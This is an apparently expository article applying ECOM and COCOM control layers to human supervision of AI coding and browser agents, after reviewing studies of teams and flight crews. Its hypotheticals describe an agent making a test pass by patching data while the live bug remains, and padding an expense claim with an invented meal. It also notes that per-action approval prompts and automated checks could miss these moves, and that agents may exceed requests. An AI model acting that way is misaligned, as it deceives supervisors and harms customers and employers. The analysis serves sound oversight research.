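Hollnagel and colleagues raise the same objection to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and largely automatic. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule to it. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has no suitable rule and has to reason the problem out.

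A more basic difference is that Rasmussen's categories depend on how familiar a task is to the person, while ECOM's depend on what the task contributes to the journey. In ECOM, steering is tracking for everyone, but in Rasmussen's scheme it is skill-based for an experienced driver and may be rule-based for a learner who is repeating an instructor's advice. Choosing a destination is targeting even when a commuter does it out of habit. An analyst can therefore use ECOM to locate a problem in, say, the choice of route, and Rasmussen's categories to help explain whether the driver applied a familiar rule in the wrong place or had no rule to apply.

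### Handing over control in air traffic control

An air traffic controller handles an aircraft only while it is in one sector of airspace and then hands it to a colleague, whereas a driver usually keeps the same car for a whole journey. Applying ECOM to air traffic control therefore requires explaining how control passes between people as well as between layers. Kontogiannis and Malakis explain this in their work on air traffic control, one of the dozens of applications of COCOM and ECOM that Woltjer and colleagues list.

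They drew on published research, field studies and observations of controllers, and added strategies for staying in control to ECOM's description of functions. They then treated events in which controllers lost control as failures to adapt these strategies. Such a failure could affect any of four activities:

- maintaining control of one's own actions
- transferring control to someone else
- coordinating with others
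- choosing a new way of working, and recovering, after control has broken down

A handover shows why the additions matter. Suppose an air traffic controller has told a pilot to descend early to leave room for a faster aircraft behind. If the next controller learns the aircraft's position, altitude and instruction to descend, but not the goal of the descent, they might reasonably cancel it and create the conflict that the first controller had prevented.

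Kontogiannis and Malakis intended their account for debriefing controllers after critical events, designing decision aids, and dividing up roles. Sorting past events into the four activities can show where to look for a weakness. It does not show that the weakness caused the event, because an analyst who already knows that control failed can easily name a strategy that somebody should have changed.

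### What the model leaves open

Hollnagel and Woods did not insist on four layers. Woltjer and colleagues quote them as writing that having multiple layers is crucial but "the specific number of layers or loops is not". Woltjer's group tried versions with three and five layers before settling on four for their first experiment, and in the second they divided planning into long-term and short-term. This flexibility lets analysts fit the model to different kinds of work. But one study may assign activities to the monitoring layer that another would assign to a different layer, so comparing their findings requires checking how each study defined its layers.

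It is also unclear whether each layer has its own control mode. Every loop resembles COCOM's cycle, which suggests that each layer might. Separate modes would solve the problem of the lost driver, whose steering could be under better control than their navigation. But the characteristics that define the modes fit some layers better than others. A tracking correction takes less than a second and needs no attention, so it makes little sense to ask how much time the driver felt they had or whether they evaluated the outcome elaborately. Those questions suit monitoring and targeting much better.

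Applied studies have not settled the matter. Woltjer and colleagues assigned control modes to whole activities, such as managing damaged engines, each of which involved several layers. In *Control and resilience within the maritime traffic management domain*, Praetorius and Hollnagel studied a service that manages ship traffic. They found a mixture of opportunistic and tactical control, and only partial support for strategic control from higher levels of the system. Control can evidently differ in quality between parts of one joint system. However, the higher levels in that study are larger groupings of the system that set the conditions for daily operations, and they do not necessarily match ECOM's layers.

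ECOM has no equations. Hollnagel and colleagues call their version qualitative and suggest adding mathematical models of particular functions, such as those at the tracking or regulating layer. Those layers are the easiest to model mathematically because their targets can be measured in units such as metres and kilometres an hour. An engineer can measure how far a car is from the middle of its lane and calculate a correction, but has no comparable way to measure how wrong a driver's choice of destination is.

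The links between the layers are equally hard to quantify. Hollnagel and colleagues write that a large disturbance may spread from tracking to monitoring, but they do not specify how large it has to be. In the journey to the meeting, the limit came from the timetable and the state of the roads, not from ECOM. To predict when a driver would change plans, a model would also need measurements of how long the driver takes to notice a problem and how often the driver reconsiders the goal.

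## How control modes and layers have been measured

Observers have to infer control modes and layers from what people say and do, because no instrument displays them. They usually watch a recording, divide it into intervals or events, and label each one. This raises the questions of whether another observer would choose the same labels (reliability) and whether the labels capture anything that matters to the work (validity).

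### Gas network teams, minute by minute

Stanton and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of COCOM. They put 96 people, mostly students, into 24 teams of four. Each person controlled the gas supply to one of four areas and had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar while demand changed without warning. Changes to the total flow of gas carried heavy financial penalties, so teams did best when their members coordinated their adjustments. Each team trained for an hour and then worked for about an hour without help.

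Members of half the teams sat together, and members of the other half worked in separate rooms with a video link and telephones. Some teams saw a three-dimensional picture of valves, pipes and gas holders. Others saw an abstract display in which six measurements formed the corners of a polygon, next to a regular hexagon that represented ideal performance. Six teams worked under each of the four combinations of room arrangement and display.

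One researcher watched the recordings and assigned a control mode to each minute. A second researcher coded 3 of the 24 tapes as a check, and the rank correlation between their codes was 0.793, where 1 is perfect. Stanton and colleagues said this justified a high degree of confidence. However, a rank correlation measures only how similarly two coders order the minutes. It would be perfect if one coder used only the top three modes and the other always chose the mode one below, even though they would never agree.

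To test Hollnagel's expectation about neighbouring modes, the researchers counted how often teams moved between each pair:

| Pair of modes | Neighbours? | Moves to the lower mode | Moves to the higher mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | Yes | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | Yes | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | Yes | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic | No | 2 | 0 |
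| Tactical and scrambled | No | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled | No | 0 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 280 moves skipped a mode. About 140 would have done so if all twelve possible kinds of move had been equally likely, since half of them skip one. The paper's introduction allows for some direct moves between tactical and scrambled control, so perhaps only two of the five are exceptions. The count could also be too low, because a coder who knows the expected order may hesitate to label a minute scrambled straight after a tactical one.

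Stanton and colleagues saw no gradual deterioration during the hour, since teams often recovered from the lower modes. Strategic control was an exception, as teams left it 19 times and returned only 5 times. This suggests that many began with long-term planning and never got back to it.

Distance had a clearer effect than the display. Both groups that sat together spent more time in tactical control than the separated teams with the abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than the separated teams with the picture. The display made a significant difference only between the separated groups, where teams with the abstract display showed more opportunistic control.

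The researchers concluded that working side by side encourages planning. But coders can detect planning only when people talk, and some separated teams began with several minutes of silence. Someone planning silently would look less tactical than someone planning aloud, so part of the difference may reflect how much people talked. The study compared how long teams spent in each mode but did not test whether the higher modes led to better control of the gas.

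### The Lund protocol

Lindbom and colleagues at Lund University replaced the coder's overall impression with a scoring key. For every five minutes of a recording, an evaluator notes how much information the team seeks, whether it compares options, whether it follows a known procedure, and whether an alarm or similar signal interrupts its plans. Each answer counts towards one or more control modes. For example, seeking no information counts as scrambled, and seeking only what the team needs at that moment counts as opportunistic. Also seeking information the team will need later counts as tactical if it uses a few sources and strategic if it uses all of them.

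Some features of the modes are invisible to an observer, such as how much time people felt they had. After the session, the team therefore fills in a questionnaire together, which yields nine more ratings. An answer that fits several modes gives each of them a fraction of a point. The score for each mode is

score = observation points ÷ 4 + questionnaire points ÷ 9

and the mode with the highest score becomes the label for those five minutes.

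Lindbom and colleagues tried the protocol on 22 fire officers who were learning to staff a command centre. Two groups of eleven each handled a plane crash and then an accident with a lorry carrying hazardous goods. In the first exercise, one group fluctuated around opportunistic control and dropped to scrambled three times, while the other stayed tactical throughout. Both were mostly tactical in the second. The instructors also thought that the steadier group was better overall and that both groups improved. The role-players at the imaginary accident scene added stress whenever a group was coping well, so the exercises were not identical and the groups probably looked more alike than they were.

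A worked example in the paper shows how much can depend on one observation. In minutes 30 to 35 of the plane crash, the first group had trouble passing information around internally and looked for none outside. It also used suitable command procedures, which counted as tactical. The evaluator could not observe the other two features, and coded the group as seeking no information. The alternative was to mark information seeking as "not observed", as the evaluator did when a team was busy with other tasks. Applying the formula to both options gives these scores:

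| Information seeking coded as | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the evaluator's choice) | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Scrambled |
| Not observed | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Tactical |

One entry moves the team by two modes, and Lindbom and colleagues report that this distinction was difficult to make. They did not have a second evaluator repeat the coding, but they recommend that future studies do so. In *Assessing team performance in healthcare team training*, Berglund (2012) tried the protocol in emergency training for medical staff and concluded that it can be used there, but that further research must overcome its remaining limitations.

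### Airline crews in two simulated emergencies

Woltjer and colleagues coded layers as well as modes. They studied professional airline crews in a research simulator, with 12 crews flying a Boeing 747 and 10 flying an Airbus A330.

The Boeing crews were approaching an airport after a long flight when the wind shifted and visibility fell, forcing them to break off the landing and climb away. During the climb, the autopilot stopped following the set heading, so the pilots had to steer by hand. Birds then struck the aircraft. One engine failed, and two others surged and stalled until the crew reduced their thrust.

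The researchers assigned each activity to a layer by its purpose. In the Airbus study, for instance, deciding to switch off a generator belonged to the monitoring layer, which the researchers renamed planning, and switching it off belonged to tracking. Three raters developed the scheme on two crews and refined it on the rest until they agreed on everything. Two of them also judged each crew's control modes by how much time it seemed to have, how it evaluated events and what it based its choices on. They gave little weight to the number of goals because they found it hard to define in practice.

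Three industry experts separately recorded whether each crew took certain desirable actions. There were seven for managing the engines, such as pulling back the thrust levers on the surging ones, and eight for the second approach, such as not landing with a tailwind. Woltjer and colleagues then compared modes and scores for nine crews:

| Crew | Control mode, engines | Expert score | Control mode, second approach | Expert score |
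|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
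| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Higher modes generally went with higher scores, with some exceptions. Crew 8 managed its engines opportunistically and scored 57%, the same as crew 10, which was mostly strategic. Crew 2 scored 63% on the second approach despite mostly opportunistic control. Each action counts for about 14 percentage points of the engine score and 12.5 of the approach score, so one tick by an expert can produce a noticeable difference between scores. The two activities also overlapped in time, and crew 11 handled one opportunistically and the other much more carefully, a difference that a single mode for the whole crew would have hidden.

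The heading failure separated the crews less well. Three had already switched the autopilot off, so they did not meet the problem in the same way. The others noticed it fairly quickly. Crew 6, one of the first three, later switched the autopilot back on to reduce its workload and checked how well it worked. Crews 10 and 12 turned the autopilot off after noticing the failure and never reconsidered. Both used the automation in the same way, but one was among the strongest crews overall and the other among the weakest.

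### Moving between layers and getting stuck

The engine problem shows what Woltjer and colleagues mean by moving between layers. In the better pattern, a crew recognises the failure and picks the relevant checklist (monitoring), discusses and carries out the steps (regulating and tracking), and then reads the instruments to see whether the engines have steadied. If they have not, the crew may revise the flight path or reconsider which runway to use. Crews 1 and 6 alternated between evaluating and acting in this way.

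Crew 5 discussed the engines at length without settling their condition or reaching a decision, until too little time remained. Crew 12 acted at once with little evaluation, and ran short of time because it chose to turn early towards the runway. Moving often between layers limits both problems, because crews soon act on their discussions and check their actions. Woltjer and colleagues inferred this pattern from diagrams of each crew's activities, without counting the moves between layers.

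The Airbus scenario tested whether crews would reconsider a goal. Shortly after take-off from Amsterdam, one engine overheated and had to be shut down. Lightning then caused a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and made the automatic thrust control unreliable, in a way that no manual described. A storm front was approaching Amsterdam. The weather was better at the alternative airports, but Amsterdam was more convenient for the airline's operations. Some crews diverted to Brussels and others landed at Amsterdam:

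| Period | Landed at | Activities coded | Actions | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes after cancelling the flight | Amsterdam | 27 | 48% | 52% |
| | Brussels | 17 | 24% | 76% |
| 5 minutes before deciding where to land | Amsterdam | 47 | 38% | 62% |
| | Brussels | 26 | 12% | 88% |

The Brussels crews planned less in total than the Amsterdam crews, although their percentages for planning were higher. In the first period, the Brussels group had 13 planning activities and the Amsterdam group had 14. Between the two periods, the Brussels group had 23 and the Amsterdam group had 90. The Brussels crews also took fewer other actions and decided sooner. The Amsterdam crews' higher share of actions just before the decision may also result from deciding late, since a crew already close to the airport has more flying to do.

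The content of the crews' planning mattered more than the amount. Woltjer and colleagues divided planning into short-term, such as asking for a heading towards a landmark, and long-term, such as asking about the weather at another airport. They plotted both over time and found no clear pattern, so they examined how each crew had reached its decision. The better-rated crews had gathered information early about matters that would affect the rest of the flight. Some of the others stayed focused on engines, descent and nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were near Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them again.

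Getting stuck does not explain another group of crews, who quickly decided to land at Amsterdam on little information and considered no alternative. They had reached the targeting layer early, but with too few observations from the layers below. Moving between layers helps only if the crew carries relevant observations from one layer to the next.

### How much the expert ratings prove

Woltjer and colleagues present the agreement between their codes and the expert scores as evidence that COCOM and ECOM are valid. This evidence is encouraging but weak, partly because the codes and scores sometimes measure the same behaviour. For the second approach, for example, the experts gave credit for reviewing the aircraft's status and options. That review also counts as the detailed evaluation that defines tactical control, so a crew that does it gains on both measures whether or not it helps them land.

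The overlap is clearer in the Airbus study. The experts' six items on anticipation included not landing at Amsterdam, and the analysis compared crews by where they landed. With all six items, the four better-rated crews took at least four of the desired actions and the other five crews took at most three. Without the Amsterdam item, crew 102 from the better-rated group ties with crew 109 from the other group at three out of five, so the scores no longer fully separate the groups, though the groups still differ on average.

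To save time and cover a broad range of performance, the researchers analysed nine of the twelve Boeing crews, five from near the bottom of the expert scores and four from near the top. Leaving out the middle also makes an association look clearer than it would across all twelve. A coder who knew about this selection would have known that each crew was probably either strong or weak. The team coded by consensus, which is common in qualitative research and helped them build a workable scheme, but it does not show whether coders working independently would have agreed.

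Woltjer and colleagues ran no significance tests because they did not regard modes and scores as comparable measurements, and they warn readers to treat their graph of the two only as an illustration. Their caution is reasonable for a sample of nine crews. The study gives a good account of how crews got into trouble, but its claim that frequent movement between layers improves performance still needs testing on crews not selected by score.

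One remedy is to measure performance using a source that the coders do not control. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 people play an air traffic control game and took performance scores from the game's logs. Players who reported more planned control did better on complex tasks if they also felt they had mental resources to spare, but worse if they did not. Both the control modes and the perceived resources came from the players' own questionnaires, so the link between those two could partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. That explanation is less plausible for the link with performance, because the performance scores came from the logs.

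### Coding a session with an AI agent

None of these studies involved an AI agent. They coded gas teams, fire officers, medical staff, pilots and players of a game. Their methods nonetheless suggest how an analyst could code a session in which a supervisor and an agent work together, although such a scheme would need its own tests. The raw material would be a log with the time of every action, prompt, reply, edit to the plan and change of goal:

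| Layer | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Each tool call and its result | The agent runs the tests, and two fail |
| Regulating | The next few steps and the limits on them | The supervisor restricts edits to one folder |
| Monitoring | Checks of progress and edits to the plan | The agent adds a step to repair the failed tests |
| Targeting | Goals that someone sets, ranks or drops | The supervisor accepts a slower page so that it can go live today |

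As in the cockpit, the analyst would assign each action to a layer by its purpose. A supervisor's refusal of a command would count as tracking if it was meant to correct a mistyped file name, but as monitoring if it was meant to reject the whole approach. The analyst would also record whether the supervisor, the agent or an automated action check made each decision, and which earlier event led to it. Without those links, the analyst could see activity at several layers but not whether anything passed between them.

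Suppose a supervisor tells an agent at 10:00 to make a web page load within two seconds without changing the database. At 10:04 a test shows that the page takes three seconds and that the database is the cause. The agent keeps adjusting images until 10:10, when the supervisor reads the test result and lifts the restriction. The log contains 40 events at the tracking layer, 6 at regulating, 2 at monitoring and 2 at targeting.

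Tracking makes up 80% of the events. If the agent had made twice as many tool calls in the same ten minutes, tracking would make up 89%, even if the supervisor had steered it in the same way. Shares of activity, which Woltjer and colleagues used for pilots, would therefore partly measure the agent's speed. The six minutes between the test result and the change of goal are more informative because they show how long an observation took to reach someone who could act on it.

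Fixed intervals would also cause problems. Lindbom and colleagues chose five minutes because a shorter interval might not give a team time to seek information and compare options, but an agent may finish an entire job in five minutes while its supervisor reads one message. Coding event by event avoids this problem for layers. For control modes, the analyst could label the supervisor and the pair separately, much as *Strategy Selection in Teams* (Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues, 2022) identified modes for two-person teams and for each member.

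Logs are weakest as evidence of control modes. If a supervisor approves a command after two seconds, the log cannot show whether they did so out of habit or because they had read the plan carefully ten minutes earlier. It also doesn't show which parts of a long output they read, how much time they felt they had, or whether they had privately given up on the goal. An agent's written plan is better evidence if the agent's later actions match it.

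An experiment by Feigh and colleagues suggests that this limitation is real. Two minutes into the last run of their airline rescheduling task, the researchers announced that a bomb threat had diverted one of the aircraft. Ten of the 16 students said the news changed their control mode, but the average time between their mouse clicks did not change significantly. In the earlier runs, the time between clicks had also not helped predict the mode students reported. The timing of someone's clicks or approvals may therefore be a poor indicator of how they are choosing.

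An analyst could also record the screen, or replay parts of the session to the supervisor afterwards and ask what they were trying to do. Stasch and Mack (2023) studied pilots handling several tasks at once and suggest that an assistance system could detect a pilot's control mode in real time. Their keywords include eye-tracking, which could show whether a supervisor looked at a command before approving it, but not whether they understood it.

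Two coders should also label the same sessions separately, without knowing how the work turned out, and report how often they agreed. The measure of success should come from outside the coding scheme, such as whether anyone had to undo the agent's changes within a month. If supervisors who often revised the plan then had fewer changes undone, the result could not come from counting the revisions in both the labels and the measure of success.

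## Which layers people and AI agents control in coding and computer use

Suppose an automatic test of an online shop's payments service is failing. The test looks up a £100 payment, of which £60 has already been refunded, and checks whether the service would allow another £60 refund. The service should reject the refund because only £40 is left, but it allows it, so the customer could get back £120. A supervisor asks a coding agent to make the test pass without editing the test. The agent can change the code and has access to a staging database, a shared copy of the live database that several teams use for trials.

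The agent runs the test, reads the refund code and looks up the payment. The code subtracts a stored total of earlier refunds from the payment, but in this record the total is blank, which the code treats as zero. The agent could rewrite the code to add up the individual refunds, which would give the right answer for every payment. It could instead type 60 into the blank field. That takes one command and makes the test pass, but the live service could still overpay customers whose records are also missing the total.

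### Who controls each step

The supervisor might approve every action, approve only a plan, or leave the agent to work unattended. The table shows who controls each step in each case:

| Step | Layer | Every action approved | Only the plan approved | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a passing test, with the test unchanged | Targeting | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Plan to find the cause, repair it and rerun the refund tests | Monitoring | Both | Both | Agent |
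| Choose the next few files to read and keep edits to the refund code | Regulating | Both | Agent | Agent |
| Run the test, query the database, edit a line | Tracking | Both | Agent | Agent |
| Notice the blank total and revise the plan | Monitoring | Both | Agent | Agent |
| Decide whether a passing test is enough or live refunds must be right too | Targeting | Both | Agent, unless it asks | Agent, unless it asks |

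In the entries marked "Both", the work is divided unequally, because the agent proposes actions and the supervisor responds to them. The permission prompt for the quick repair would show a command that sets one field to 60. A supervisor who knows the database may realise that running it means settling for a passing test. One who doesn't will see a harmless edit and approve it, and the agent will in effect have made the targeting decision. The column for approving every action therefore shows what a supervisor could control, which may be more than they actually do.

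An automated check may still review an unattended agent's actions. It reviews them one at a time, so it works mainly at the tracking layer. A check that screens only for dangerous commands would not block the agent from filling in one field of a trial database, because the agent has permission to do that.

### What the supervisor stops seeing

When an agent takes over a layer, the supervisor usually also loses the observations that came from doing that work. A supervisor who approves each action can see the query return a blank total and may wonder how many live payments have the same gap. The supervisor might then change the goal from repairing a test to halting refunds until someone has checked the live records. If the supervisor approved only the plan, the blank total goes into the agent's context and may never reach anyone who knows what it could cost the shop. The supervisor learns that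 the test passes, which would be true after either repair.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe a slower form of the same loss. In July and August 2025, the three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, who all used agents for professional work at least weekly. Developers felt distant from code they had not written and found it harder to check. One who wanted to change something as small as a font size first spent quite a while working out the code. Writing code is mostly tracking and regulating, but it also teaches developers how the program fits together, which they later need to know for monitoring.

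Supervisors can recover some of this feedback by reading the agent's changes afterwards, but they may have to read the same code several times. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too. If a repair has 200 lines and needs three corrections, a supervisor who reads it all once and again after each correction will read 800 lines.

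Keeping every layer does not fully solve the problem either. The blank total could be one of 40 results to approve in a session, and a tired supervisor could easily miss it. A short message from the agent saying that the total was blank, and that live records might have the same problem, would give the supervisor better feedback than all 40 prompts. An agent can take over tracking without depriving the supervisor of important observations only if it recognises which ones to report.

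### Subgoals and the shared targeting layer

An agent that breaks down its task gives itself subgoals. In the payments repair, one might be to find out why the service treats £100 as still available, and another to make the stored total equal 60. Each subgoal then serves as a target for the faster loops.

Breaking down a goal counts as targeting when a subgoal settles a priority that the supervisor left open. It can otherwise belong to ECOM's monitoring layer, which also produces plans and objectives. Once the agent aims to make the stored total equal 60, it has ranked a passing test above correct live refunds, a ranking the supervisor never chose and may not know about. The supervisor and the agent therefore share targeting whenever the original goal allows more than one definition of success, as most short instructions do.

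Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and agents divide such decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

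In ECOM's terms, planning decisions belong to targeting and monitoring, and execution decisions mostly to regulating and tracking. The agent's 30% share of planning decisions is consistent with people and the agent sharing the targeting layer, but does not prove that they do. If all of the agent's planning decisions were about which approach to take, it would be doing part of the monitoring, and people would still control all of the targeting. Separate figures for choosing an approach and for deciding what counts as done would help show whether the agent shares in targeting.

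In the same study, Claude took more actions per prompt when it controlled the upper layers. It averaged about 10 overall, about 8 where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. This is an association, and the type of task could explain part of it, since a request for a whole new program leaves more to plan and do than a request to correct one line.

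### Filing an expense claim in a browser

The layers also apply to an agent that operates a screen. Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim £180 for one night in a hotel, using a form on the company's website. At the tracking layer, the agent clicks on a field, types the amount and checks that it appears in the next screenshot. At the regulating layer, the agent completes the page in order and waits for the receipt to upload before moving on.

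The form then rejects the claim because the company pays at most £150 a night. Noticing the rejection and looking for another way to file the claim is monitoring. The agent could claim £150 and leave the employee £30 short, or ask a manager for an exception and wait. It could also enter £150 for the room and £30 for an invented meal, which the form would accept. Choosing among these options is targeting, because the agent has to decide how to rank the employee's money, the delay and honesty, and the instruction to file the claim didn't include a ranking.

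The expense claim is harder to supervise than the payments repair, despite having far fewer steps. No automatic test can show that the £30 was for a meal, and the final click enters any false claim in the company's records under the employee's name. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that software is unusually easy to oversee because people can test, compare and review it before release, so the habits it observed in people using coding agents may not carry over to other work. Most of the evidence on how people divide the layers with agents comes from coding.

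### How experienced developers divide the layers

Experienced developers tend to keep control of the upper layers and check the agent's work in the lower ones. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. The university-led team also analysed survey answers from 99 other developers. All participants had at least three years of professional experience. The data were collected between August and October 2025.

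Eleven of the 13 developers were designing something new, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written. Two of the plans had 70 or more steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt. Giving the agent only a few steps at a time lets a developer do much of the regulating as well as the monitoring.

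Developers who knew the work better checked the lower layers more closely. Nine were working in their own field and reviewed every change. Three were working outside their field and let the agent lead the implementation. These three did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program, and two refused software packages the agent proposed to install. The remaining developer wrote the code himself. People who cannot judge individual edits can evidently still do some monitoring, although they have to rely more on whether the result appears to work.

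The survey answers mostly support people keeping control of the upper layers. Among respondents who mentioned having agents follow a well-defined plan, 28 considered agents suitable and 2 did not. For high-level plans, such as designing a whole system, 13 considered agents suitable and 23 did not. No respondent said agents could replace human decisions. The payments repair would be a favourable case for an agent, since one respondent found an agent highly effective at fixing a bug when a specific failing test pointed to it. But eight of the 13 developers in the observed group said agents may do more than anyone asked, for example by creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. An agent that does this is pursuing subgoals its supervisor did not set.

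These developers may be more careful than most. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, received 249 responses, and used 99 of them. Developers who are thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also check more than they would alone.

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues point the same way about planning, but they suggest that developers watch agents less while they work. The researchers distinguished four forms of oversight. They did not use ECOM, so the layers in this table are an interpretation:

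| Form of oversight | What developers did | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Targeting and regulating |
| Co-planning | Drafted plans with the agent and split tasks into small parts | Targeting and monitoring |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at logs or reasoning, and stopped the agent if necessary | Monitoring |
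| Post hoc review | Read the changes and ran tests | Monitoring, using results from tracking |

"Real-time monitoring" here means watching an agent work and intervening, which is narrower than ECOM's monitoring layer. Developers rarely did this, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that real-time monitoring was unnecessary for small tasks because the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. If they are right, developers moved monitoring to before and after each run rather than neglecting it. This becomes less safe as tasks get longer, because more can go wrong before the next check.

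The four forms follow a sequence partly because the interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. The sample was small and came mostly from one well-funded company, so the study shows that these forms of oversight exist but not how common they are.

### How control shifts with experience

Anthropic's February study measured the division of control on a larger scale, again using the company's own product. As people gained experience with Claude Code, they gave up more of the tracking layer. Those with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

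Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. In ECOM's terms, users move from tracking to monitoring as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead stresses that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose only four percentage points, from 5% to 9%.

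A rough calculation shows what the difference means for a whole session. Anthropic's later study found about four turns in a typical session. If interruptions were equally likely in every turn and independent of one another, then

chance of at least one interruption = 1 − (1 − rate per turn)⁴

This gives 19% at a rate of 5% and 31% at a rate of 9%. Even among experienced users, about two sessions in three would have no interruption. The people in those sessions may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may have been doing something else. An analyst can treat an interruption as evidence that someone noticed a problem, but can infer little about who was monitoring from a session without one.

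The study also reports separate averages for auto-approval and interruptions, so it doesn't show whether the same sessions had more of both. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so some people may simply have been changing a setting they disliked. Now that auto mode is the default, a new user can hand over most of the tracking layer without choosing to.

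Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. When turns last 45 seconds, the supervisor can do nearly all the monitoring between them, but during a 45-minute turn the agent has to check progress and revise its plan itself unless the supervisor is watching.

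The reasons for stopping show which layers Claude and people dealt with. When Claude stopped itself, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, which belongs to monitoring, 13% were to clarify a vague request, which usually concerns targeting, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Of the interruptions by people, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% changed the requirements. People therefore seldom used interruptions to revise the goal, although they may have done so between turns. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

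Expertise in the task matters as well as experience with the tool. In its later study, Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert to about 12. These figures are consistent with developers handing over 1.8 steps at a time, because a step is an instruction from the developer and an action is something the agent does. An agent told to repair the refund check might need a dozen actions for that one step.

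Sessions with users rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success meant that a classifier judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Part of the difference may come from how Anthropic defined the ratings. Precise instructions and requests for verification counted towards expertise, and they also make verifiable results more likely. A session with a badly chosen goal can also count as a verified success. For example, the payments agent could fill in the blank field and satisfy the supervisor while the live service kept overpaying customers.

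### The Joint Control Framework

Totals and averages do not show when control passes between a person and an agent within a session. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, developed the Joint Control Framework to record such changes. An analyst identifies the processes and controllers involved, works out the levels at which they interact, and then plots the interactions over time on six parallel lines. The analyst marks perception points, where a controller can receive information about the process; decision points, where it can decide what to do; and action points, where it can affect the process.

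The six levels draw on ECOM and two other models. The last column applies them to the payments repair:

| Level | ECOM layer | In the payments repair |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | None | Recognising a fault that may be costing the shop money |
| 5. Effects | Targeting | Customers never get back more than they paid |
| 4. Values | Targeting | A quick repair weighed against a reliable one |
| 3. Generic | Monitoring | The usual routine of finding, repairing and retesting a fault |
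| 2. Implementations | Regulating | Fitting that routine to this code and database |
| 1. Physical | Tracking | The blank field and the edited line |

Lundberg and Johansson give two examples from traffic control. In the first, a controller in a simulated tower checks the radar, the wind and the runway before clearing an aircraft to land. All the perception points are at level 1, but some of the decisions, such as whether the aircraft is ready to land, are at level 6, so the controller has to use their own knowledge to connect the two. In the second, a design for managing drones over a city, the operator sees a map of congestion and sets a limit on congestion, both at level 4, and the automation decides which drones may take off. The operator no longer has to infer congestion from individual drones, but may find it hard to tell how the automation produced its figures.

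The prompt for the quick repair is flawed because the supervisor sees a command and can approve or refuse it at level 1, but has to decide at level 4 whether a quick repair is good enough. Approving a plan instead would raise the perception and action points to level 3. If the agent asked whether to repair the code for every payment or only complete this record, the information, the decision and the reply would all be at level 4. The supervisor might still want to check the blank field at level 1 before trusting the question.

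Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, propose a design based on a similar idea. A person and the automation work in parallel at different levels, such as goals and plans, and the automation consults the person when it can no longer manage alone. No design can do this perfectly because, as Lundberg and Johansson argue, always presenting the right information at the right time would require anticipating events perfectly. For example, an agent that did not recognise the blank total as a problem would have no reason to ask about it.

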